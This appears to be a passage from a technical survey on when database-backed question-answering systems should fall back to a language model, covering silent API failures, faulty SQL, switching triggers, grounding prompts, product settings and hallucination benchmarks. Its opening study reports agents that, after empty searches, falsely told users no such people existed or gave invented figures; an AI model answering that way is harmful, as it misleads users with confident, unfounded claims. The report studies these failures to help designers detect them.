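Li and colleagues then gave twelve language models the people-search tool and everyday requests, such as finding engineers at US companies. The tool's description of the department setting gave only one of the eighteen accepted terms, "executive", as an example. The service accepts `hr`, for example, but not `human_resources`. The models chose an unaccepted term in all 88 attempts. For two other settings, whose descriptions listed the accepted terms, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts.

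The team also let the models continue to a final answer. In 94 of these runs, the last search returned no results, although the people in question exist. A separate language model classified the answers.

| What happened after an empty result | Share of 94 runs |
|---|---|
| The agent tried a different value | 12% |
| The agent recovered any matching records | 0% |
| The answer falsely stated that there were no such people | 41% |
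| The answer did so without any hedge | 28% |
| The answer contained an invented figure | 12% |

One model answered, "There are no people who work in human resources at US companies." Another model, asked the same question, gave a figure of about 120,000, which the tool had not returned.

The retries failed because the models tried synonyms. One model searched for information security staff using "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was `it`. Another model removed the department filter and received 42,619,384 records. Reporting those records as engineers would have been a worse answer.

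The researchers count an agent as noticing the failure only if it retried, so 12% is probably too low. Some answers included a warning that the department value might be wrong, even though the model had not tried another. Most answers contained some kind of hedge, which is better than a flat denial, but a user who can't see the query would struggle to work out what went wrong.

### Listing the accepted terms

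Listing the accepted departments in the schema reduced missed terms from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89, with the same models and requests. This change takes an API's publisher very little work, and it lets software reject any unaccepted term that a model still sends.

However, a valid term can still return the wrong records. The researchers found the accepted departments by trial and error, and their list has no entry for engineering. A model limited to that list can avoid an empty result by choosing `it`, but many engineers don't work in IT. The figure of 0 of 89 counts only silent failures, so it doesn't show how often the records matched the request.

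Li and colleagues found this problem in a car-search service whose description lists a vehicle's condition as "used or new". The service also accepts `cpo`, for certified pre-owned cars, but the description omits it. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested `used` in all 23 attempts and received plausible lists of the wrong cars. The three-call test can't detect this error because the service returned exactly the cars the query specified. Adding the missing term to the schema removed the error, so a list of accepted values helps most when it is complete.

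For tools with no such list, Li and colleagues advise agents to repeat a filtered search without the filter if it returns nothing. This shows whether the database has any records to search, but not whether the filter's value was valid. If the agent knows a valid value, repeating the search with that value would be more informative.

### The same faults in scientific databases

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) found similar failures when they sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 free public research APIs. Ten APIs ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. Three dropped a filter if its value contained a typo, and six of the 14 that the team could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested without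 reporting an error. In all, 11 of the 15 failed silently. These results show that the faults are widespread, but not how often users encounter them, because the team made the mistakes on purpose.

Dip and colleagues use a check that needs no list of accepted terms. If a filter works, the records that match it and the records that don't must add up to the total:

N(matching) + N(not matching) = N(all)

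If the people-search service ignored both a company-size range and its opposite, each search would return all 160,884 records, and the sum would be twice the total. Comparing the sum with the total is less reliable when the database is incomplete, because a person whose company size is missing may match neither search, so the sum can fall short even if the service works properly. The check also misses faults that affect all the counts consistently.

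Such checks are still necessary with better models. On a test catalogue with planted faults, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of runs without the check, compared with an average of 74.0% for seven open-weight models. Greater reasoning ability can't make up for the missing check, because the faulty responses gave the model no sign that anything was wrong.

Information can also be lost between the database and the agent. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 biological databases and similar tools. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. For example, BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, showed the organism for one model in its website's search results, but its API returned an empty value. An agent would reasonably conclude that the database lacked the fact. The researchers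 also describe a tool that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as all of them. They searched the tools' documentation for likely faults before testing, so the total does not show how often such failures occur.

### Missing and outdated records

Even a correct query can return a wrong answer if the database is incomplete. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a search for the astronomer who discovered the most planets. If Geoffrey Marcy is missing from the database, the query returns whoever comes next. Because the result is a name rather than an empty list, nothing in it shows that anyone is missing.

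A model may also substitute a fact that the database has for one it lacks. Wei and colleagues' query for the fastest runner in the first 100-metre semi-final at the 2012 Olympics returned Usain Bolt instead of nothing, because Wikidata did not record which semi-final a sprint result came from. The query had answered a different question, and the correct answer was Justin Gatlin.

Outdated records are harder to notice because they were once correct. In *ODKE+*, Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues (2025) describe a system that Apple uses to keep its knowledge graph current. They found that facts appear on Wikipedia an average of 69 days before they appear on Wikidata. Populations, net worth, partners and children are among the facts that often go out of date. The delay for any one fact may differ widely from the average, and the paper gives few details of how the team measured it, but two months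 is long enough to affect answers about recent events.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study that uses obscure facts to estimate the size of language models, includes a check of Wikidata against the web. The results varied greatly by type of fact:

| Type of fact in Wikidata | Share that passed the web check |
|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% |
| Founding year | about 95% |
| Founder | 75% |
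| Sculptor of a work | about 70% |
| Screenwriter | 50% |
| Headquarters | 25% |

Wikidata still placed the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019. Some sculpture entries named the foundry that cast the bronze instead of the artist. The percentages are rough because they come from only about 120 checks of obscure facts, spread over many types. They do suggest that some types of fact in Wikidata deserve more trust than others. A founding year is probably safe to repeat, but a company's headquarters deserves a date beside it or a second source.

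Wei and colleagues compared values returned from Wikidata with answers from Wikipedia tables. With their largest model, 61.4% of the returned values did not fully match Wikipedia's answer, but not all of these mismatches were Wikidata errors. Wikidata was more detailed in 11.3% of cases, and Wikipedia was in 9.4%. Another 2.0% reflected changes over time, such as the date of the last episode of *Designated Survivor*, which moved when the series got another season. The remaining 38.7% were different answers, which included both real conflicts and the results of badly written queries. A returned value is therefore weak evidence of a correct answer, whatever caused the mismatch.

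### SQL that runs and returns the wrong answer

Company databases have the same problem. If a query fails to run, the system can pass the error message back to the model and ask for a correction. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. Apart from queries that ran out of time, the corrections fixed every execution error but one. They did not fix queries that ran but returned unintended results, for example because the model had confused two columns with similar names, since those queries produced no error message.

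Business terms cause many of these mistakes, because a database's list of tables and columns rarely defines them. In *AgentOnto*, Pan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that one set of retail questions relied on 46 business concepts that the database's structure did not capture. The same company may define "revenue" in two ways, and "customers" may mean people who registered or people who bought something, but a query will run whichever meaning it uses.

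*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) tried to measure how often this leads to a wrong answer. Lee wrote 400 tasks for two artificial company databases. In about half, the system should ask for clarification, decline or refuse instead of giving a number. On the 80 test tasks, 75.4% of the answers from a directly prompted model were wrong or should not have been given. Lee's own system, which applies fixed rules before and after each query, reduced this to 35.1%. Both figures are much higher than ordinary use would produce, because so many of the questions had no valid answer. Lee discloses that phrases from the test questions got into his system during development, which makes the comparison less reliable even though he removed them before the final run.

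Rules that inspect the result can still let wrong answers through. Lee's checks test for missing filters, wrong dates, empty results and impossible values. They rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed were wrong on one set of questions, and 8 of 24 were wrong on another.

Even SQL experts write queries that run but are wrong. Researchers measure text-to-SQL systems, which turn questions into SQL, against reference queries written by human experts. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples they examined from one widely used test and 62.8% of those from another. The errors include ambiguous questions as well as faulty queries. The kindergarten mistake at the start of this section comes from one of these tests, whose writers treated grades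 1 to 12 as equivalent to K–12. Another query was meant to find the weather near a point but swapped the point's longitude and latitude, so it searched in the wrong place.

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) gives an example from a database that stores cars' fuel economy as text. When a query sorts text, "9" ranks above "40" because the comparison begins with the first character. The reference query for the most fuel-efficient car therefore returned a Citroën. A language model converted the text to numbers first and returned a Mazda, but the test marked this better answer as wrong. The study estimates that 17.5% of the 508 questions it examined have a faulty reference query.

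Published accuracy scores for these systems can be too high or too low. Jin and colleagues corrected 100 examples and retested 16 systems on them. Scores changed by between −7% and +31% in relative terms, and one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, moving from seventh place to first. A designer can better estimate how often a database component returns wrong answers by checking a sample of its answers by hand, on the company's own data, than by relying on its published score.

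## How the system decides to switch

A question-answering system can switch from the database to a language model at six points, ranging from before it writes a query to after it drafts a reply. The trigger at each point uses different information, so each misses different failures.

| Trigger | What it examines | Threshold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | The question and a description of each source | Usually none: a model picks | Facts missing from a source that sounds right |
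| Check that the database can answer | The question and the list of tables and columns | Yes or no, or a minimum probability | Missing values and ambiguous questions |
| Confidence score on the query | One or more drafts of the query | A minimum score, tuned on sample questions | Mistakes the model makes consistently |
| Check of the query against the question | The question and the finished query | Yes or no | Gaps and errors in the records |
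| Error or empty result | The database's response | An error or zero rows, sometimes after retries | Every wrong result that isn't empty |
| Check of the returned answer | The question, the result and the reply | Yes or no, or a level of confidence | Plausible answers to a slightly different question |

Most of the studies below test whether a trigger stops a system from answering, in systems with no language model to fall back on. When the trigger wrongly rejects a correct database answer, the user of such a system gets no answer, while the user of a system with a fallback gets the language model's guess instead.

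### Routing the question

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building workplace chatbots, can use a language model to choose which knowledge sources to search. According to Microsoft, if an agent has more than 25 sources, a GPT model narrows them down by reading their descriptions. Because the model doesn't look at the records at this stage, it can pass over a table that holds the answer but has a poor description, or choose one that sounds right but lacks the answer.

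A router can also decide whether to look anything up. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) let small models they had trained choose, for each question, whether to search Wikipedia or answer directly. The standard models searched for only 34–41% of questions, depending on the test, and 15–22% of their answers were unsupported. Commercial models are far larger and probably choose better, but they too have to judge what they know before seeing any search results. A designer can avoid this problem by running the lookup every time, as WikiSP does.

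### Asking whether the database can answer

The next trigger compares the question with the database's schema, its list of tables and columns. In *Query Carefully*, Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025) built such a check for OncoMX, a cancer research database with 25 tables. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the schema, the question and rules for when to reply "unanswerable question" instead of writing SQL. The check has no numerical threshold because the model either writes a query or declines.

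For the test, GPT-4o proposed questions that OncoMX can't answer, and the researchers selected 80 of them, ten in each of eight categories. With the rules alone, the model recognised little more than a third. When the prompt also included examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions, it recognised nearly 80%, but the categories differed greatly:

- **No suitable column:** "What is the 3D protein structure of the EGFR gene product?" The model caught nearly all of these.
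- **No such value:** "List all genes overexpressed in Martian cancer tissues." It caught half.
- **Several possible columns:** "What is the score for EGFR in lung cancer?" It caught 30% at best.

Like FactFinder's check, this one can detect which kinds of fact the database stores but not which values it holds. Missing the Martian question does little harm, since the query should return nothing and a later trigger can catch that. The question about a score is more dangerous because the model picks one of the score columns and returns an ordinary-looking number.

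These percentages are rough, because one question moves a category's score by ten points. Also, for each question tested, the software picked the most similar unanswerable examples from the rest of the same set of 80. Real users' questions would have fewer similar examples in the prompt.

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of what happens when a prompt makes models more suspicious. It paired 1,800 ordinary text-to-SQL questions with flawed versions and gave both to 16 models. One flawed question refers to a "person with id 5" in a database where it isn't clear which table "person" means. A model may silently assume it means an actor and write a query that runs.

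The researchers used three prompts. One simply requested SQL, another warned that the question might contain errors, and the last stated that it did.

| Prompt | Flawed questions detected | Sound questions for which models wrote SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Request for SQL | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| "May contain errors" | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| States that the question is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% |

The last prompt is false for every sound question, so the 52.3% partly measures how readily models act on a false statement. Given that prompt, Qwen3.5-397B wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the sound questions. The milder warning is closer to what a designer would use, and some models responded to it well. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected 70.6% of the flaws and still wrote SQL for 99.5% of the sound questions.

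Newer models are also better at noticing flaws when nobody tells them to look. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 detected 26% of the flaws and GPT-6.1 Sol detected 42%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 detected 28% and Opus 5.5 detected 49%, the highest of the 16 models.

Half of the questions in this test were flawed, which is more than a designer should expect in practice. Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic. At that rate, the average model with the mild warning would flag about 14 flawed questions and 14 sound ones in every 100. With the stronger statement, it would flag 19 flawed questions and 54 sound ones. A system that sent every flagged question to a language model would then replace many good database answers.

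Detection depended heavily on the type of flaw. With the mild warning, models detected 97% of questions that contradicted themselves but only 24% of ambiguous ones, the same weakness that Saxer and colleagues found. They also detected only 59% of cases in which the schema lacked a table or column that the question needed, much worse than the near-perfect result for missing columns in OncoMX. The likely reason is that nothing in OncoMX resembles a protein structure, whereas the altered schemas still contained related columns that a model could use instead.

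### Setting a threshold

A plain yes or no gives the designer nothing to adjust, but a score does. Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRefusal*, compute one from a language model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes the question and schema. A small second network reads the activations from one layer, near the middle of the model, and estimates the probability *p* that the database can answer. The system refuses if

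*p* < τ

where τ is the threshold. The team chooses τ using a set of development questions. A designer might, for example, look for the value that catches the most unanswerable questions while keeping wrongful refusals below a set limit. All of this happens before the model writes any SQL. Training the second network takes about 300 labelled questions and ten minutes on one graphics processor.

The researchers compared this score with two that depend on the model's output. For *semantic entropy*, the model wrote ten answers to each question, and the researchers measured how much the answers disagreed. For *self-evaluation*, the model estimated whether its own answer was correct. The F1 scores below, all for Qwen3-8B, combine the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the system refused.

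| Method | Average F1, four tests | F1 on TriageSQL |
|---|---|---|
| LatentRefusal | 88.8 | 87.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 70.0 | 66.6 |
| Self-evaluation | 68.0 | 56.3 |

The published accuracy and precision for TriageSQL, one of the four tests, imply that about half its questions were unanswerable, so a program that refused every question would have an F1 of about 67. Semantic entropy did no better, and self-evaluation did worse. LatentRefusal was clearly useful, since it refused 99.8% of the unanswerable questions, but about 23% of its refusals were of questions the database could answer.

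Agreement between drafts is a poor guide to correctness when a model misreads the question in the same way every time. Drafts that mean the same thing can also look different, because SQL offers many ways to write the same query. Ren and colleagues compared the text of the drafts instead of running them, because they wanted to avoid running doubtful queries, and they acknowledge that this may understate what semantic entropy can do. In a system that can only read the database, running ten drafts and comparing the results carries little risk and would be a fairer test.

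LatentRefusal sometimes accepts a question it should refuse when the database has a column with a similar but different meaning, such as gross profit instead of revenue, and it is weaker on questions that need several tables. It also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an API generally don't provide. Ren's team tried prompting one such model, DeepSeek-Chat, to refuse unanswerable questions, and its F1 averaged 83.2, which is probably good enough for many designers to try first.

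### Comparing the query with the question

Once the parser has written a query, a second model can check whether it matches the question. In 2025, Gashkov, Eltsova and colleagues tested this with 13 language models in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models as Judges for SPARQL Query Correctness*. Each model received the question, the SPARQL query and the names for the query's Wikidata identifiers, followed by "Are the query and the question identical?", and could answer only yes or no.

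In one of the paper's examples, a German question is about who wrote *The Interpretation of Dreams*, but the query searched for books by Stanley Deser. A reader who sees the names can easily tell that the query has the wrong person and looks for books instead of an author. A model that saw only `wd:Q2331679` would have much less information for spotting the error.

The queries came from two existing parsers, QAnswer and MST5, which answered questions in English, German and Spanish. If the checking model rejected a query, the system discarded it and gave no answer. The table shows how many English queries the system kept.

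| Checking model | QAnswer: right | QAnswer: wrong | MST5: right | MST5: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 308 | 81 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 57 | 13 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 104 | 33 | 37 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 112 | 66 | 61 | 22 |

Only 30% of QAnswer's original queries were correct. DeepSeek-R1 32B checked these queries, and 76% of those it kept were correct. It discarded only a fifth of QAnswer's correct queries but more than half of MST5's. Llama 3.3 70B kept more correct queries from both parsers but accepted more of QAnswer's wrong ones. A designer should therefore test a checking model on queries from the parser it will work with.

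The smallest models rejected almost everything, yet the study's main score still counts this as a large improvement. It gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and gives zero for no answer. QAnswer's English score before checking was

(130 − 308) / 438 = −0.41

The score counts an unanswered question as zero, so a model that rejects every query raises the score to zero without answering any questions. DeepSeek-R1 32B raised it to 0.16. This scoring suits a system that abstains, but a fallback system responds to each rejected query with a language model's answer, which may be right or wrong. The value of the check then depends on how accurate those answers are, which Gashkov and colleagues did not test.

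This trigger should be able to catch WikiSP's mistake with *A Bronx Tale*, because the words "filming location" would appear next to a question about where the film is set. It can't catch an error in the database itself, so a correct query for Roku's headquarters would pass the check and still return the old city.

### Errors, empty results and retries

The simplest trigger is a database error or an empty result. Many systems first ask the model to correct a failed query, and *Query Carefully* allows up to three attempts. Saxer and colleagues found that this removed the database errors but increased the number of wrong results.

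Such repairs can make a fallback system less reliable, because a repaired query may run but return the wrong value, which looks like a success. If the query had failed with an error, it would have set off the trigger, and the system could have abstained or labeled the model's answer as a guess. If a designer allows repairs, it makes sense to compare the repaired query with the question before using its result.

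An empty result is also an unreliable trigger, because it may be the correct answer, as with the county that had no fatal crashes.

### Checking the returned answer

The last chance to switch comes when the system has a result or a drafted reply. FactFinder's second model call happens at this stage, and in testing it declined to answer for most of the deliberately mismatched results.

Amazon Q Business, an assistant from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, answers from a company's own data and has an optional check for hallucinations in its replies. According to AWS's *Using global controls in Amazon Q Business*, the software edits a reply if the check detects a hallucination "with high confidence". AWS doesn't give a number for that threshold. The check works only on replies based on text, so it skips answers from tables, which are the kind a database-first system would produce. It is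 also off by default and can't run alongside the product's automatic routing, which is on by default.

### The prompt as a switch

Many systems give the retrieved facts and an instruction to a language model, which answers from the facts, from memory or from both. These systems have no separate program that decides when to switch, so the wording of the instruction largely determines whether they fall back.

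*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) measured the effect of the grounding instruction by comparing a strict and a permissive prompt on 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, using six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The strict prompt told the model to "answer the question using only the provided facts" and to list the facts it had used. The permissive prompt told it to use the facts "along with your own knowledge". The scores are F1 values from 0 to 1.

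| Facts supplied | Strict prompt | Prompt that allows memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |
| Facts for a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| Facts for the right question | 0.579 | 0.627 |

The score of 0.299 comes from a third prompt, which told the models to answer to the best of their knowledge. Canedo did not run the permissive prompt without facts, but the gap between 0.299 and 0.035 is large enough to show that the strict instruction suppresses most answers from memory. A reworded strict instruction brought the score down to 0.019, so the effect doesn't depend on one phrase.

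The second row represents a lookup that has gone wrong, for example because the entity linker chose the wrong entry. Under the strict prompt, almost no correct answers remained. Canedo attributes this to models declining to answer, but also warns that models don't signal that the supplied facts are wrong. Refusals and wrong answers both get an F1 of zero, so the score can't show which a user would have seen more often.

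Under the permissive prompt, the models still answered some questions correctly despite the wrong facts, nearly always from memory. F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could answer unaided and 0.006 on the rest. A model is unlikely to have learned the contents of a private company database, so as a fallback it will seldom be able to supply a fact that the lookup missed.

The six models also responded differently to the same permissive sentence. With the wrong facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.027 and GPT-5 scored 0.387. GPT-5's score was slightly higher than its 0.334 with no facts, but the prompts for those two figures differ, so the small rise may mean little. The gap between Haiku and GPT-5 is large, so replacing one model with another can change how often a system effectively falls back, even with the same prompt.

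### What the strict prompt costs

A designer would most like to know what they lose by using the strict prompt when the lookup has worked. Canedo explains why the last row of the table doesn't show this, although it seems to.

The strict prompt requires the reply to begin with "Answer:", whereas the permissive prompt allows ordinary prose. The scoring program first looks for a line beginning with "Answer:". If there isn't one, it uses a second method to find the answer in the prose. The second method raised scores only for the permissive prompt.

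The permissive prompt was 0.045 ahead of the strict prompt with the second method on, but 0.039 behind with it off. Both differences are statistically significant, although they come from the same replies. Collecting more replies would not show which prompt is better, because the result depends on how the program reads them.

The strict prompt also changes two things at once, since it restricts the model to the supplied facts and makes it cite them. Canedo found in a separate experiment that asking for citations before the answer lowered F1 by 0.021. A proper test would use the same reply format for both prompts, use a scorer that handles both kinds of reply equally well, and vary the restriction and the citations separately.

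There is better evidence that the restriction lowers scores when the lookup returns incomplete facts. The supplied facts contained the answer for only 16 of the 43 questions taken from QALD, a harder set. On these 43 questions, the models scored 0.270 with the facts and the strict prompt, and 0.427 when they were given no facts and allowed to use memory.

Canedo originally concluded from such comparisons that supplying facts made models worse at complicated questions, then retracted the claim because the comparison had also changed the instruction, which caused much of the difference. The retraction is right about the cause, but of the two complete set-ups, the one that relied on the model's memory still gave better answers to these questions. That advantage would probably disappear on private data.

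### Restricting answers to a directory

Some designers omit the fallback. *TRACE* (Hasan, Cure and Sarkar, 2026) describes a chatbot that recommends food pantries in Kansas from a directory of about 800. A plausible guess from a language model could send somebody to a pantry that has closed or never existed, so the system is meant to recommend only pantries in the directory.

If the user doesn't give a location, TRACE asks for a ZIP code, city or county. It then retrieves a few matching pantries and checks their descriptions for other conditions, such as whether visitors need identification. If none fit, it retrieves the next few. A language model then writes the reply from the pantries that fit. TRACE asks the user a question or searches again where a fallback system would turn to the model's memory.

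The researchers tested 16 language models on 1,000 artificial questions. With a basic text search, an average of 10.54% of replies included a pantry that wasn't in the directory. Storing locations and opening hours in a knowledge graph made the search more accurate and reduced this average to 2.12%. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 5.71% to 0.61%, and the smallest model's fell from 18.09% to 5.39%.

No model's hallucination rate reached zero, because the model still writes the names in the reply and can add one that the directory doesn't list. Software could prevent this by checking each name against the directory before the user sees it. Hasan and colleagues counted a real pantry as a hallucination if the directory didn't list it, so the rates don't measure how often the models invented pantries. They don't explain in their published design what the system replies if no pantry in the directory fits.

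### Training a model not to remember

Cohen and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge from the model by replacing the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as `PERSON184` before training. The model could then learn how language works without learning which facts belong to which name. When the model is used, software makes the same replacements in the question and any supplied text, then restores the real names in the reply.

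The team trained pairs of models that differed only in this treatment. In the largest run, without any supporting text, the standard model answered 33.8% of questions on LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, while the treated model answered 3.7%. But the treated models did better than the standard ones when given Wikipedia passages. On a set of questions from Google users, a treated model scored 44.9%, compared with 35.7% for its standard counterpart, and abstained on 19% of questions instead of 11%.

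The treated models also searched more often when they had the choice, for 47–56% of questions. Their rate of unsupported answers was lower, at 9–13% compared with 15–22%, but a model that knows very little can evidently still make something up.

The models were small, and even the largest run used 20 billion tokens (pieces of words), very little by commercial standards. The software that replaces names also misses 10–13% of them. It isn't clear how well the method would work in a model large enough for general use.

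A language model with little knowledge of its own could read database results and write replies, but it would be almost useless as the fallback. A designer who wanted a fallback could send failed lookups to a second, ordinary model. This would also keep the two sources separate, because the first model would have little knowledge to mix into the database answers.

### Settings in commercial products

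Companies that buy a ready-made system usually control the fallback with a setting. In Copilot Studio it is called "Use general knowledge". Another Microsoft page calls it "Allow ungrounded responses" and advises people to check what the model produces this way. When the setting is on, an agent can answer questions unrelated to its own sources. Microsoft's training page *Add knowledge to an agent* recommends turning it off if the agent should answer only from information its builder supplied. Web search has a separate setting.

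According to a Microsoft support article, an agent that has its own sources and general knowledge turned on will use both, rather than answering from the model only after the lookup fails. A single reply could therefore combine a company record with something the model learned in training. In one case Microsoft describes, the setting also led an agent to answer from the model instead of running the builder's scripted response for questions it didn't recognise.

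Turning the setting off may not always be enough. Another Microsoft support article describes a customer whose agent still seemed to mix learned knowledge with its specified source, and it suggests that the setting may not have worked as intended. Written instructions can also fail. In January 2025, a user on Microsoft's community site reported that an agent in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing product, kept using general knowledge despite instructions not to. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is, but they are a good reason to test an agent with questions its sources can't answer before relying on the setting.

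Amazon Q Business, which closed to new customers on 31 July 2026, has a setting that lets it "fall back to LLM knowledge" if it finds no answer in the company's data. By default, this setting restricts answers to company data. A separate option lets users send questions straight to the language model, and AWS has enabled it by default in new installations since October 2024. AWS states that in this mode, if a user attaches files that don't contain the answer, the system automatically answers from the model's knowledge. An administrator who wants to rule out such answers needs both settings off.

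## How accurate fallback answers are and when they are worth giving

Whether to turn on one of these settings depends on how often the model is right and how much harm a wrong answer does. The best models of late 2026 answer roughly 60–70% of difficult factual questions correctly from memory. The share they get wrong varies much more, from about 5% to over 20%, because some models abstain far more often than others. These figures come from general tests, and the questions that a database lookup fails to answer tend to be harder.

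### What current models can answer from memory

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who work for the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of parametric knowledge in *AA-Omniscience*. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models must answer without searching, and they may abstain. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a version with 3,000 questions, leaving out those that had become too easy.

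The test produces three figures for each model:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score** is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong.
- **Hallucination rate** covers only the questions the model did not get right. It is the share of those to which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none.

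In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The share of wrong answers follows from the published figures. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, so it got 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrong. For Carbon, the hallucination rate of 11% supplies a second equation:

right − wrong = 54

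wrong = 0.11 × (100 − right)

The solution is about 59% right and 5% wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%, but this is not the share of its answers that are wrong. The last column is closer to what a user would experience. It shows about one wrong answer in four from Fable 5.1 and one in fourteen from Carbon.

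Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it achieves this by giving up many correct answers. Its net score is not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

Results were much worse a year earlier. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and even the leading models had net scores only slightly above zero.

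Newer models don't always guess less, though. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than its predecessor, Fable 5 (67.2% compared with 65.4%), but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% compared with 63.6%). Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model didn't get right shows that Fable 5 gave wrong answers to 22.0% of all questions and Fable 5.1 to 23.8%. Right and wrong answers therefore both rose by 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed the same. A small part of Fable 5.1's results may come from an older version of Claude, because Anthropic redirects requests to it when safety filters flag them.

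Google's SimpleQA Verified is a similar test, with 1,000 short questions about dates, people, places and numbers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models are now old, so the best current scores are probably higher.

These percentages would underestimate accuracy on everyday questions, because the tests are hard by design. The people who compiled SimpleQA chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering kept some that were difficult for newer models.

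A few sentences in a prompt can also greatly change how often a fallback model declines to answer, so a designer can't treat that rate as fixed. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that in the group's own runs, when models were given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 the group added an instruction that called the test a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Across the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

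### Why rare facts are harder

A language model can work out some answers from general patterns. For example, it can guess that a person called Giuseppe Rossi was born in Italy, and it will often be right. But no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so the model must have learned the date itself.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use birthdays to show why a model that always answers will inevitably make some errors. Statisticians can estimate how many facts a sample is missing by counting those that appear in it exactly once. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once. The paper's result implies that the model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

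The result applies to a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, before developers train it to behave as an assistant. It also assumes that the model's probabilities match how often its statements are true. A model will inevitably not know some rare facts, but it doesn't have to hallucinate them. Later training can teach it to abstain, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no factual errors.

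This matters for fallback because the same facts tend to be missing from databases and from training text. A little-known person is likely to have both a sparse Wikidata record and few web pages. Other facts are missing only from the database. Wikidata has no publisher for the novel *Writers & Lovers*, but reviews and booksellers' pages name one, so a model has a good chance of answering correctly.

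Accuracy can also vary widely between kinds of fact, as the GenSPARQL models' results for Nobel laureates and World Cup footballers showed. A model with 68% accuracy on a general test may therefore fill more or less than 68% of a database's gaps correctly.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues also argue that common tests encourage models to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers choose and train models partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to the main tests and stating it in the instructions, so that a model can determine how confident it needs to be before answering.

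Epoch AI scores models this way, reporting the share of right answers and explicitly telling models to guess. The instruction is reasonable because a cautious model and an ignorant one would otherwise get similar scores. But for a designer, the score measures how much a model knows, not how often it would mislead a user.

Google's own scoring for SimpleQA Verified gives some credit for caution, but less than it may seem. It combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, using the same F1 formula as before. With *R* right answers from *A* attempts at *N* questions, this simplifies to

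F1 = 2*R* / (*N* + *A*)

Answering one more question raises the F1 score if the answer's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model that scores 0.70 therefore gains from any guess that is more than 35% likely to be right, although most guesses near that level would be wrong.

Some scoring has become stricter. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in the company's overall index and avoiding hallucinations a weight of 5%. With these weights, answering one more question would raise the index score of a model with Carbon's results only if the model had at least about a 58% chance of being right.

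It isn't clear how much such changes affect the models that companies release. AA-Omniscience penalized wrong answers from the start, yet Fable 5.1 guessed more than Fable 5. This fits the argument that developers care more about accuracy on other tests, but it could also be because customers prefer a model that answers.

### The questions that reach the fallback

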